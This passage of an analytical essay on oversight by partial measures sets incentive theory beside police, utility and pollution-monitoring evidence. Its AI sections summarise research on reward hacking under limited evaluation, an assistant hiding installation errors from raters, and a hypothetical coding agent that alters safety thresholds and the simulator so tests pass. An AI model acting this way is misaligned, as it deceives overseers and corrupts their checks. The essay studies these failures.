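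*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) contains the best-known general result of this kind. It analyzes how an employer should pay an agent who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The agent divides effort between the tasks, and the employer pays a wage that rises linearly with noisy signals of the results. The agent will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, because work becomes unpleasant only beyond a certain point.

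Suppose that there are two tasks, that the employer can measure only one, and that the agent puts some effort into both. Leaving aside the agent's dislike of risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured task is worth to the employer. The term *d* is the unmeasured effort that the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the tasks are equally valuable and *d* is 0.6, the bonus should be only 40 per cent of what measured effort is worth. If *d* is 1, there should be no bonus. If the tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured task alone would justify.

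In the benefits office, the penalty for complaints works like this bonus. Preventing missed payments is measured, but getting calculations right is barely measured at all. A ministry that increases the penalty without any idea of *d* may be encouraging displacement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he ignores detail entirely. If he can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leads him to put no effort into detail. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that the contractor will do decent work without a bonus, so it doesn't support removing penalties from an agent who would do nothing without them.

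They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The ministry could hold one team to account for complaints about payments, and have inspectors check the work of a separate team that calculates allowances. The manager could then no longer reduce complaints by having the same people rush their calculations.

Oversight that distorts an agency's mix of effort can still be better than no oversight. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an agency that drafts a regulation and an overseer, such as a court, that can only accept or reject it. The overseer can see some of the agency's effort, such as the written record and the replies to objections, but not the informal analysis behind them. Both sides want a better regulation, but only the agency bears the burden of the work. Each kind of effort improves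 the regulation independently of the other, but doing more of either makes further effort of both kinds harder.

To illustrate these assumptions with invented numbers, suppose quality is twice the square root of visible effort plus twice the square root of hidden effort, and cost is half the square of total effort. Without a demand from the court, the agency puts 0.63 into each kind of effort, and quality is 3.17. If the court requires 1.0 of visible effort, the agency cuts its hidden effort to 0.47, and quality rises to 3.36. Dividing the same total effort evenly would have given 3.42. The court's demand therefore wastes some effort but still produces a better regulation. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that this holds whenever the agency goes ahead under a binding demand.

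That reassurance doesn't apply to an overseer who only counts complaints. The court in the model knows the agency's costs, infers its hidden effort from its visible effort, and rejects any regulation it expects to be worse than the existing rules. The agency also cares about quality for its own sake and doesn't want to hide its work, whereas a caseworker who is avoiding complaints may be eager to hide theirs.

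Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to AI. Their agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter λ sets how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than what the designer really wants. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into unevaluated dimensions than the designer would choose, and typically puts in less.

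The proof does not establish the size of the loss, which can vary widely. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, only one is evaluated, and quality in each rises with the square root of effort. When λ is 0.5, the unevaluated dimension gets a fifth of the effort instead of half, and total quality falls by 5 per cent. When λ is 0.9, it gets about 1 per cent of the effort, and total quality falls by 23 per cent.

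Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents gain tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of those pairs needs checking, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. Their result weakens when work on a measured dimension of quality also improves an unmeasured one.

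A single overall score can cover several dimensions, so they go too far in treating it as if it covered only one. The number of complaints is also a single figure, and it would track harm well if every harm were equally likely to be reported. How well a score works depends on how much weight it gives each thing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the reward mixes how acceptable an answer really is with a spurious feature that raters happen to like. Suppose acceptability has a weight of 0.6 and the spurious feature 0.4. An answer with 0.9 for acceptability and 0.1 for the spurious feature scores 0.58, while one with 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.66, so training favours the worse answer.

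Wang and Huang's proofs cover only displacement under a fixed evaluation. They offer only a conjecture about suppression, with a partial argument. They suggest that as an agent becomes more capable, extra effort on the task brings diminishing gains, and beyond some threshold the agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate.

### Objectives that leave something out

A count of complaints omits any harm that nobody can report. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the equivalent problem for an AI system whose objective omits something people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, only some of which are in the objective. People want more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each has a lowest possible level.

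If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the system could score higher by shifting some resources from an omitted attribute to one in its objective.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can sum to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, total value rises to 20, with all four at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only this score would have no reason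 to stop the system when total value peaked.

The loss is modest here because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad. If that holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any objective that omits it eventually pushes total value below any given level. They prove that the result isn't guaranteed without compactness. The guarantee also doesn't cover the miscalculated allowances, which have a small weight in the number of complaints rather than none.

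One proposed remedy is to make the system leave the attributes omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. Nobody knows how to do this reliably when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Another is to keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. But someone has to notice which neglected attribute has become important, and complaints won't reveal that if the people affected can't complain.

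In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the highest-scoring plan. The objective must contain at least *D*/*a* of information about the designer's real preferences, where *a* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance expected from optimising an arbitrary objective.

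If acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, and *a* is one in a million, the bound is only 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is vastly larger, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of them. They may be right, but this is a judgement about how complicated the world is and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, and they relax this assumption only by grouping outcomes that are equally good.

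Their hypothetical example involves both displacement and suppression. A coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which trades frequent small outages for the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

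Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising even an objective with very little information can improve on doing nothing, if a limit keeps the agent close enough to harmless default behaviour. The recommendation system was likewise beneficial at first and harmful only later. But the proof shows only that a suitable limit exists, and a designer would still have to find it.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

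A rater may care about every kind of harm but see only some of what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person who compares partial records of an AI's work, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever record suggests the better result. Training then favours behaviour that looks best to this person.

They illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. The following numbers are invented. A successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. If half of all attempts fail, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average when the assistant leaves errors visible and −0.5 when it hides them.

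When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error. Otherwise she assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore values such a log at −0.3, against −1 for one that reports the error. The assistant that hides errors appears to be worth 0.85, and training favours it. This is alarm suppression, and it increases the harm as well as hiding it. Training would stop favouring it only if she suspected a hidden failure behind more than a third of the logs that don't mention the installation.

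Lang and colleagues prove that training with raters of this kind must produce at least one of two faults when no behaviour that looks best to the rater is actually the best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a record fully determined by what happened. One fault is deceptive inflation, in which the work looks better because the rater overestimates it by more than she would have overestimated the best behaviour. The other is overjustification, in which the AI reduces her underestimates in a way that makes the work worse, for instance by filling the log with detail she would rather not read.

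In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that worse behaviour can look best only if the evaluator's error in its favour is at least as large as the real value lost. In the software example the error is 1.35 and the loss is 1, so hiding errors makes the assistant look better by 0.35 per task. They then add a monitor that reads the full record and a verifier that checks the monitor's accusations. Honesty is the assistant's better choice if the expected penalty for proven deception exceeds the gain from the evaluator's errors, and if the verifier is accurate enough for the monitor to do best by reporting truthfully. Half of the tasks in the software example involve a hidden failure, so the penalty must be above 0.7 if the monitor catches every one, and above 7 if it catches one in ten.

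Collecting more ratings doesn't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues show that some values can remain undetermined even with unlimited comparisons from a rater whose beliefs the designer knows exactly. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant added the command that hides errors, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two cases. A system that learns from those ratings could come to treat the command as good. In other cases, including their example of excessive logging, the ratings contain enough information.

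A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), therefore explicitly models what the evaluator believes. In the simplest case, the system that learns from the ratings receives only what the evaluator saw. If it receives the full record instead, it can learn to attribute the evaluator's approval to the hidden command.

If the rater knew exactly how the AI behaved in general and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average and the AI would gain nothing by hiding errors. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's court comes close to this because it can work out what it doesn't see, but most people who rate AI answers can't.

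However, missing information does not prove bad aims. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) say that an assistant interferes with observation if another available action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but left the person better informed. They prove that an assistant with the same goals as the person will sometimes do this. For example, if people make more mistakes when they have all the details, a helpful assistant may leave some out. An overseer who finds a short letter or a sparse log still has to check how it affected the reader's decisions.

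### When fewer complaints do mean less harm

If every harm has the same reporting chance, the office gains nothing by trading one harm for more of another. Roughly equal chances are often enough for a fall in complaints to show that harms have fallen. If the overseer knew that all the reporting chances lay between 30 and 50 per cent, a fall from 55 complaints to 23 would be good evidence of fewer harms, because there must have been at least 110 before and there could be at most 77 now.

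Complaints also remain useful if displacement is difficult. The only available trades may be bad ones, such as twelve miscalculations for each missed payment, or displacing a harm may take more work than preventing it. Sometimes the same work prevents both harms. A caseworker who reads the whole file is more likely to pay on time and to get the amount right, so pressure to reduce complaints about missed payments also reduces the miscalculations that few people report. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, incentives should be strong in this case. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson likewise find that hidden effort rises with visible effort if the two reinforce each other strongly enough.

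Having many independent complainants raises the lowest reporting chances. If *n* people could each independently notice a harm and report it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 5 per cent, that is 5 per cent for one person and 64 per cent for twenty. The agent also finds it harder to suppress complaints, since it has to keep all twenty people quiet. But if all twenty rely on the same misleading letter, they are not independent, and the chance of a report may stay close to 5 per cent. Victims who cannot complain themselves benefit only if other people notice the harm and are willing to report it.

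An overseer who knows the reporting chances can correct for displacement by giving more weight to complaints about harms that people rarely report. After the manager moves the staff, the 10 complaints about missed payments count double and the 13 about miscalculations count twenty times, which gives 20 + 260 = 280, the true total. The estimate is rough, because chance alone could easily move the 13 up or down by three or four, which would change the total by 60 to 80.

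The same correction fails when the office suppresses complaints. If the office makes missed payments harder to report, the overseer receives 18 complaints about them and 5 about miscalculations. Her old weights give a harm estimate of 36 + 100 = 136, although total harm is still 200. She would get the same figures if the office had prevented 64 missed payments, so she has to check a sample of payments herself to find out which happened.

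## Police officers under changing complaint rules

A police officer who wants fewer complaints can treat suspects better, or he can stop and arrest fewer people. Suspects notice rough treatment, but a burglary victim rarely finds out how hard the officer looked for the burglar. He can therefore practise displacement by replacing force, which people report, with neglect, which they mostly don't.

It is hard to establish how often officers do this. Cities usually tighten their complaint rules after a scandal, which also changes how residents treat the police. Los Angeles is especially informative because its police department tightened the rules in 1998 and quietly loosened them in 2002.

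### Two changes of rules in Los Angeles

In 1997 the Los Angeles Police Department discovered that officers in one of its anti-gang squads were committing crimes. One had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from the evidence room. Courts later overturned more than 100 convictions, and the department settled lawsuits for $125 million. The affair became known as the Rampart scandal, after the area where the squad worked.

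In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied how officers responded to the two changes in the complaint rules that followed. In his earlier model, officials give in to clients who can complain about them. In the police case, the clients are suspects.

In 1998 the department began investigating every complaint. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, and the number it upheld rose from 539 in 1997 to 1,372 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997.

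Even a baseless complaint could damage a career, because the department would not promote or transfer an officer while a complaint against him was open. In 1999 the average investigation took almost nine months. Many officers believed that gang members were coordinating complaints to hold back the officers most effective against them. In a survey that year, 80 per cent of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake, and 58 per cent said that a complaint from the public had harmed their career.

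The investigators could not keep up with the complaints, and more than 9,500 were pending at the end of 2000. An agreement with the US Department of Justice, in force from June 2001, gave the police five months to resolve each complaint. In 2002 they met this limit in only 51 per cent of cases. That November, the agreement's independent monitor warned that the backlog threatened the whole arrangement. Five days later the department told its staff, but not the public, that commanding officers could now classify a complaint as "non-disciplinary", which meant that no punishment would follow.

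The total number of complaints stayed above 5,000 a year, but the number the department upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006. Most of those it still upheld came from its own staff. In the final quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, it upheld 274 of 315 complaints about avoidable car collisions, which usually came from inside the department. It upheld only 8 of 821 complaints about unauthorised force and none of 150 about racial profiling.

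### How officers responded

Officers called their response to the 1998 rules "drive and wave", because they drove past people instead of stopping them. Prendergast measures this response by the number of arrests per reported crime, which fell 40 per cent between 1998 and 2002 and had returned to its 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious offences that American police statistics call Part 1 crimes, the ratio fell 29 per cent and then recovered about half of that.

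Narcotics arrests fell 44 per cent between 1998 and 2001 and then recovered completely. A panel that reviewed the Rampart scandal reported that many officers would act only on radio calls, so that they never had to justify approaching someone. Drug dealing seldom leads to a radio call, so an officer who waits for one will make few drug arrests.

The large falls came only in 2000, two years after the new rules. Prendergast attributes the delay to slow investigations, since officers didn't know how a complaint could affect them until they saw what happened to their colleagues. This looks more like learning from experience than foresight.

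The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department polices many nearby communities and did not change its complaint rules. Its arrests per crime varied by no more than 4 per cent after 1998, and they changed little even at the nine stations surrounded by areas that the Los Angeles Police Department patrols. Arrests by the FBI, the California Highway Patrol and other agencies inside the police department's territory also changed little. Something specific to the police department must therefore have caused its fall in arrests, which occurred at 17 of its 18 stations.

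The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When Prendergast compares the two departments on serious crimes other than aggravated assault, the police department's arrest rate drops by about 26 per cent if every type of crime at every station counts equally, but by only 12 per cent if common crimes count for more.

The loosening of the rules in 2002 is in some ways better evidence that complaint rules affect arrests than the tightening in 1998. Residents who had read about Rampart might have become less willing to help the police, which alone could have reduced arrests. In 2002 the public heard nothing about the new rules, and arrests still recovered. But William Bratton, who had a reputation for active street policing, also became police chief that autumn, so the complaint rules may not explain the whole recovery.

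Reliable figures on force and street stops begin only after the 2001 agreement, so they cover only the loosening of the rules. The use of force per serious crime rose by about 35 per cent. Officers used force 1,653 times in 2002 and 2,139 in 2003. Stops rose from 587,201 in 2002 to an average of about 875,000 a year between 2004 and 2006, an increase of 49 per cent, although Prendergast's text puts it at 60 or 70 per cent.

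Upheld complaints fell by almost three-quarters, but the department had become much less willing to uphold a complaint and officers were using force more often, so the fall was poor evidence that misconduct had declined. Prendergast thinks it unlikely that officers had simply started to behave better, because people went on complaining at about the same rate as in 1998 and 1999, and because stops, arrests and force, which usually lead to complaints, all became more common.

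### When suspects' complaints curb force

Prendergast explains the withdrawal with a model of an officer, a suspect and a victim. The officer decides whether to engage with the suspect and, if he does, whether to use excessive force. He values arrests, and engaging makes an arrest more likely, with force making it more likely still. The suspect complains about force, and the victim complains if the officer seems not to have engaged.

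With probability φ, an encounter goes as the officer intends. Otherwise, an encounter he meant to keep peaceful turns violent, or one he meant to be violent stays peaceful. An investigator who mistakes proper conduct for excessive force has the same effect on the officer as an encounter that turns violent against his intention.

Write *a* for the officer's benefit from engaging, after subtracting the effort, and *g* for the extra benefit from force. Write *s* for the penalty he can expect once force has occurred, and *v* for the penalty he can expect if he doesn't engage. Withdrawing is then worth −*v* to him, engaging without force is worth *a* − (1 − φ)*s*, and engaging with force is worth *a* + *g* − φ*s*. He engages without force only if

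*g*/(2φ − 1) ≤ *s* ≤ (*a* + *v*)/(1 − φ).

Force is worth the risk to an officer if *s* is below this range, but if *s* is above it, even an officer who means to behave well has too much to lose from an encounter that goes wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, *a* is 1, *g* is 1.8, φ is 0.8, and *v* is 0 because victims never complain. The officer then behaves as the public would want when *s* is between 3 and 5.

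| Expected penalty once force occurs | Value of engaging without force | Value of engaging with force | Value of withdrawing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Uses force |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | Engages without force |
| 6 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0 | Withdraws |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 stops the officer from using force, and raising it again to 6 makes him withdraw. A small penalty for neglecting victims would prevent the withdrawal. If *v* were 0.4, withdrawing would be worth −0.4 to him, and he would keep working without force even with *s* at 6.

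Some officers won't behave well at any penalty for force. If *a* is only 0.4 and victims never complain, the upper limit on *s* is 2, while the lower limit is still 3. As *s* rises past 2.75, this officer goes straight from using force to withdrawing. Only a higher *v* could get him to work without force.

The Los Angeles records suggest that *v* was very low. In the first quarter of 2005 the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only 9 were about failing to investigate properly. Others concerned lapses such as miscounting money. Victims also have little basis for complaining. Only about one serious crime in five leads to an arrest, so they can infer little about how hard an officer tried when there is no arrest.

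Arrest figures also suggest that victims' complaints did not keep officers working. Drug sales usually have no victim to complain when an officer ignores them, so if complaints had kept officers working, drug arrests should have fallen much more than other arrests. On Prendergast's figures for 1998 to 2002, drug arrests fell 40 per cent and other arrests fell 34 per cent.

He considers paying or promoting officers for arrests, but that would reward force and false arrests as well as honest work. An officer also makes only five or six arrests for serious crime a year, too few to judge performance. He prefers making it easier to open an investigation into neglect, or checking a random sample of unsolved cases, which is a form of police-patrol oversight.

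Prendergast also warns that body cameras could drive officers to withdraw, because they make suspects' complaints more credible and so raise *s*. Kim (2021), in *Essays in Personnel Economics of Policing*, compared more than 1,000 American police agencies that adopted cameras at different times and found no sign of such withdrawal. Killings by police fell 58 per cent after adoption, with no detectable fall in arrests. In New Jersey, where Kim had records of all uses of force, they fell 20 per cent.

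One possible reason is that a camera also protects an officer who behaved properly. In the example above, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 widens the range of penalties that produce good conduct from 3–5 to 2.25–10. More accurate investigations therefore make it much easier to deter force without driving officers away.

### What the public loses when officers withdraw

Fewer arrests are not necessarily harmful. In Prendergast's model, force leads to arrests, so an officer who stops using force makes fewer arrests, and society is better off. He declines to say whether the Los Angeles rules were inefficient overall, because people disagree about how much rough policing a given reduction in crime is worth.

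Many real arrests also achieve little. *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) compared Chicago officers who worked the same shifts in the same area. Arrests by officers with the most complaints in the previous year were 10.5 per cent less likely to lead to charges than arrests by officers with none, and 14 per cent more likely to end in a verdict of not guilty. People who are arrested but not convicted still have an arrest record, which employers and landlords may see.

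Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, studied a 2011 federal investigation of Seattle's police, which increased scrutiny before it led to any new rules. Officers made 24 per cent fewer stops on their own initiative. Campbell found no detectable rise in serious crime and could rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3 per cent.

More than 90 per cent of the reduction came from traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity, although these had made up only 55 per cent of the total. Officers seem to have dropped the stops that mattered least. They also protected themselves by writing arrest reports that were 26 per cent longer. Campbell had no complaint records, so the study cannot show whether officers also treated people better during the stops they still made.

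The withdrawal in Los Angeles went further and may have led to deaths. Homicides in the police department's area rose 49 per cent between 1998 and 2002, while they did not change in the sheriff's. By 2006 they had fallen 35 per cent in the police department's area while rising slightly in the sheriff's. Prendergast concludes that the complaint rules affected homicides, but he draws no conclusion about crime as a whole. He adds the caveat that before 1998 homicides had been falling faster in the police department's area than in the sheriff's.

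He singles out homicide because arrests per homicide fell from 1.08 to 0.67, a drop that potential killers might notice. Arrests per burglary fell only from 0.17 to 0.12. But if homicides rose by 49 per cent, homicide arrests fell by only about 8 per cent, so the ratio fell mainly because there were more killings. A wave of gang murders that were hard to solve would have produced similar figures, so the evidence that withdrawal led to deaths is considerably weaker than the evidence that officers withdrew.

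### Closer scrutiny without withdrawal in Chicago

In *The effect of police oversight on crime and misconduct allegations*, Rivera and Ba (2023) tried to separate the effects of oversight from those of public outrage. A scandal brings both at once, so they looked for moments when Chicago officers had new reason to worry about complaints but the public barely reacted. The first version of the paper, *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera, 2019), used police union memos that warned officers of what complaints could do to their careers. Officers began to monitor themselves, and serious complaints fell significantly, with no change in crime or in how much work officers did.

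A later version, in Rivera's dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), ties the two events to unexpected court rulings and reports the same pattern. It contrasts them with a major scandal, after which officers made fewer stops and used less force while crime rose. The 2019 version reports that complaints also rose after a scandal. If so, complaints rose while officers used less force, probably because angry residents had become more willing to complain.

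Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, used Chicago's roughly random assignment of complaints to supervising investigators. Most disciplinary investigations there ended because nobody had signed a sworn statement, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Evaluation of the Use of the Affidavit Override* (2023). Some supervisors obtained these statements more often than others, so similar officers faced different risks of a full investigation.

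Officers whose cases went to stricter supervisors accumulated fewer new complaints in the first three months. Before a scandal hit the department, they also made more arrests than officers with more lenient supervisors, the opposite of drive and wave, but after the scandal they made fewer. Because cases were assigned to supervisors at random, this is the most direct evidence that the same kind of scrutiny can improve an officer's work in calm conditions and discourage it in tense ones.

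An adverse finding also seems to improve conduct. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023), in *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, report that Chicago officers committed less misconduct after the city upheld an allegation against them. They found no sign that the officers had moved to desk duty or were doing less work. They attribute the improvement partly to worries about promotion, salary and good assignments.

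Mikdash (2023), in *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force*, found no effect on arrests or force in another large American city, which she agreed not to name. Dispatchers there send the nearest officer to each emergency call, so officers under investigation cannot choose easier calls. She compared how often calls ended in arrest or force just before and just after someone filed a complaint against the officer. The chance of an arrest did not change noticeably, and she could rule out a fall of more than 4 per cent. Her estimates for force are less precise, and the main ones are consistent with a fall of up to 25 per cent.

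Upheld complaints and suspensions made no clear difference either. The only hints of an effect were that officers made fewer arrests after the department upheld a civilian's complaint and more after it upheld an internal one. Both estimates were statistically weak, and one or two out of twelve such estimates would probably look like this by chance.

### Why officers withdrew in some places and not others

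Mikdash's results conflict with Prendergast's less than they seem to. The Los Angeles officers avoided complaints by acting only on radio calls. Mikdash studied only what officers did after a dispatcher had sent them to a call, so her data could not show an officer driving past a drug deal. She also measured the effect of one more complaint in a department where investigations were routine. About three-quarters of the officers faced at least one between 2014 and 2021, and the most common punishment was counselling. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the rules changed for everyone at once, and dismissals more than quadrupled.

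Public anger probably explains part of the difference. *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) reports that contacts between police and civilians in Chicago fell by almost 90 per cent in the month after the federal government announced an investigation. According to Campbell's summary, the paper found more broadly that such investigations reduced policing and raised crime only when they followed a viral incident. Jordan and Kim's results before and after a scandal fit this explanation.

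But anger cannot explain everything, because Seattle's officers cut back without much public outrage, and arrests in Los Angeles recovered after a change the public didn't know about. The effect of a complaint on an innocent officer may matter as much. In Los Angeles, an open complaint blocked promotion for months whether or not it was true, so good conduct gave an officer little protection compared with avoiding people. The model represents this as a low φ. By contrast, the officers in Rozema and Schanzenbach's study were responding to a finding of wrongdoing, which they could avoid in future by behaving better.

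None of the studies tests this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for every result. In Chicago, for example, investigators presumably made mistakes both before and after the scandal, yet the effect on arrests reversed. Still, both the explanation and the model support the conclusion that a department can investigate many complaints without reducing its officers' effort if it closes baseless ones quickly and doesn't penalise anyone until it has reached a finding.

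### Whether fewer complaints meant less misconduct

An officer who meets 40 per cent fewer people will receive roughly 40 per cent fewer complaints even if he treats each of them as before. Rivera and Ba can set this explanation aside because officers did as much work after the union memos as before. The officers may therefore have behaved better in each encounter, or the people they met may have become less likely to complain.

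Complaints in Chicago help identify which officers cause trouble. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, summarising work by Schanzenbach and Rozema, reports that officers who moved to a different district drew about as many allegations as before, so the number of allegations depends on more than where an officer works. According to Mikdash, their research also shows that the officers with the most complaints generate the most legal damages.

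A measure that separates good officers from bad ones can still mislead about changes over time. Rozema and Schanzenbach measure later misconduct by counting further civilian allegations. If an officer learned from his punishment how to talk people out of complaining, their data would show an improvement. Ba (2020) found in *Going the Extra Mile* that people in the same city who had to travel further to complain completed fewer complaints and experienced more force.

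Court records help because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. Ba and colleagues followed Chicago officers after an Illinois appeals court made complaint records public in March 2014, and again after the union president wrote to members about the ruling that August. Complaints fell by 37 to 60 per cent. After the ruling, officers also made fewer arrests that ended without charges or in a not-guilty verdict, and this decline was largest among officers with no recent complaints. For these officers, at least some of the fall in complaints probably reflects better policing.

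The officers with the most complaints changed their arrests the least after the ruling. Complaints against them fell more than for any other group after the union president's letter, but they also showed signs of withdrawing from police work, so the evidence that their conduct improved is the weakest of any group.

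## Field data on harm that is hidden, postponed or passed to outsiders

If an electric utility's costs fall and the state commission leaves its prices alone, customers pay too much, but few of them know enough about those costs to object. Leaver used this situation to test her model of officials who avoid criticism. Her data include electricity prices, so they capture some of the harm that customers didn't report.

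### Longer terms and lower electricity bills

The test depends on how long commissioners serve, because minimal squawk and industry capture predict opposite effects of longer terms. In Leaver's model, reputation matters more to a commissioner with a short term. If she discounts the future at a yearly rate *i* and serves a term of *T* years, the weight of reputation relative to public spirit is

1 / [(1 + *i*)ᵀ⁺¹ − 1].

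At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the weight is 3.6 for a four-year term, 2.5 for six years and 1.4 for ten. Commissioners with longer terms should therefore be more willing to upset a company by opening a price review when its costs are falling. If companies bribe commissioners, longer terms should make such reviews rarer, because corrupt relationships take time to build. Under either theory, term length should not matter when costs are high, since the commission then has no reason to cut prices.

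Leaver followed 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Each sold to households in only one state, so she could match it to a single commission. The records give the date of each review but often omit whether the company or the commission asked for it, which is a problem because both theories concern only the reviews that commissions start.

Five of the states changed their terms during the period, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five. In these five states, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990. In the 24 states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell from 57 to 25 per cent. The share fell by 26 percentage points more where terms became shorter, but the standard error is almost 15 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Records that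 start earlier cover 11 states that shortened their terms between 1976 and 1988. In those states, the share of utilities under review was also 26 points lower on average after the cut.

Leaver then controlled for the utilities' finances, the commissions' other rules and each state's politics. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for the utilities whose costs had fallen most, and there was no effect for those whose costs had risen most. The difference between these two effects was not statistically clear when she compared each utility only with itself over time, perhaps because so few states changed their terms.

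An extra year of term was also associated with household electricity prices that were lower by 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household per year. That estimate is based on average household use of about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what American households typically use. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7.

The price data partly make up for the lack of records on who requested each review. If companies seeking to charge more had requested the extra reviews, longer terms should have come with higher bills.

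The main rival explanation is that commissioners who serve longer gain experience, which may make reviews easier for them to run. But a state that shortens its terms doesn't lose its experienced commissioners immediately, and reviews dropped soon after the change rather than gradually. When Leaver added a rough measure of each commission's experience, the effect of term length under falling costs became stronger. A better test would follow individual commissioners through their terms, but she left that to later research. Her results count against bribery as the only motive, though some commissioners could have been both open to bribes and worried about their reputations.

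Unreported harm can persist because agents shift it to where it draws no complaint, or because it arises for other reasons and goes uncorrected when nobody complains. The two cases look alike at any one moment, but harm that agents shift on purpose should move when oversight changes. Reviews fell after states shortened commissioners' terms, so some commissioners were probably responding to their career prospects, whether or not they thought of it that way.

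### Cleaner air on the days that count

Air pollution is a clearer test because researchers can measure it when the regulator isn't measuring it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, or fine airborne particles, and uses local monitors to check whether each county complies. Many monitors take a sample only once every six days, which costs about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. This is police-patrol oversight, but the EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance. Residents are unlikely to complain about pollution on the other days because they can't see a small rise in particles.

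Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored once every six days. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. Weather and working hours don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the higher pollution on unmonitored days.

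Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the monitoring schedule. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap. Neither did more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to enforce. After 490 of the six-day particulate sites shut down, the gap around them disappeared.

The gap was also largest in counties with the most at stake, exceeding 7 per cent when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit. Zou detected no gap when the level had been far below the limit.

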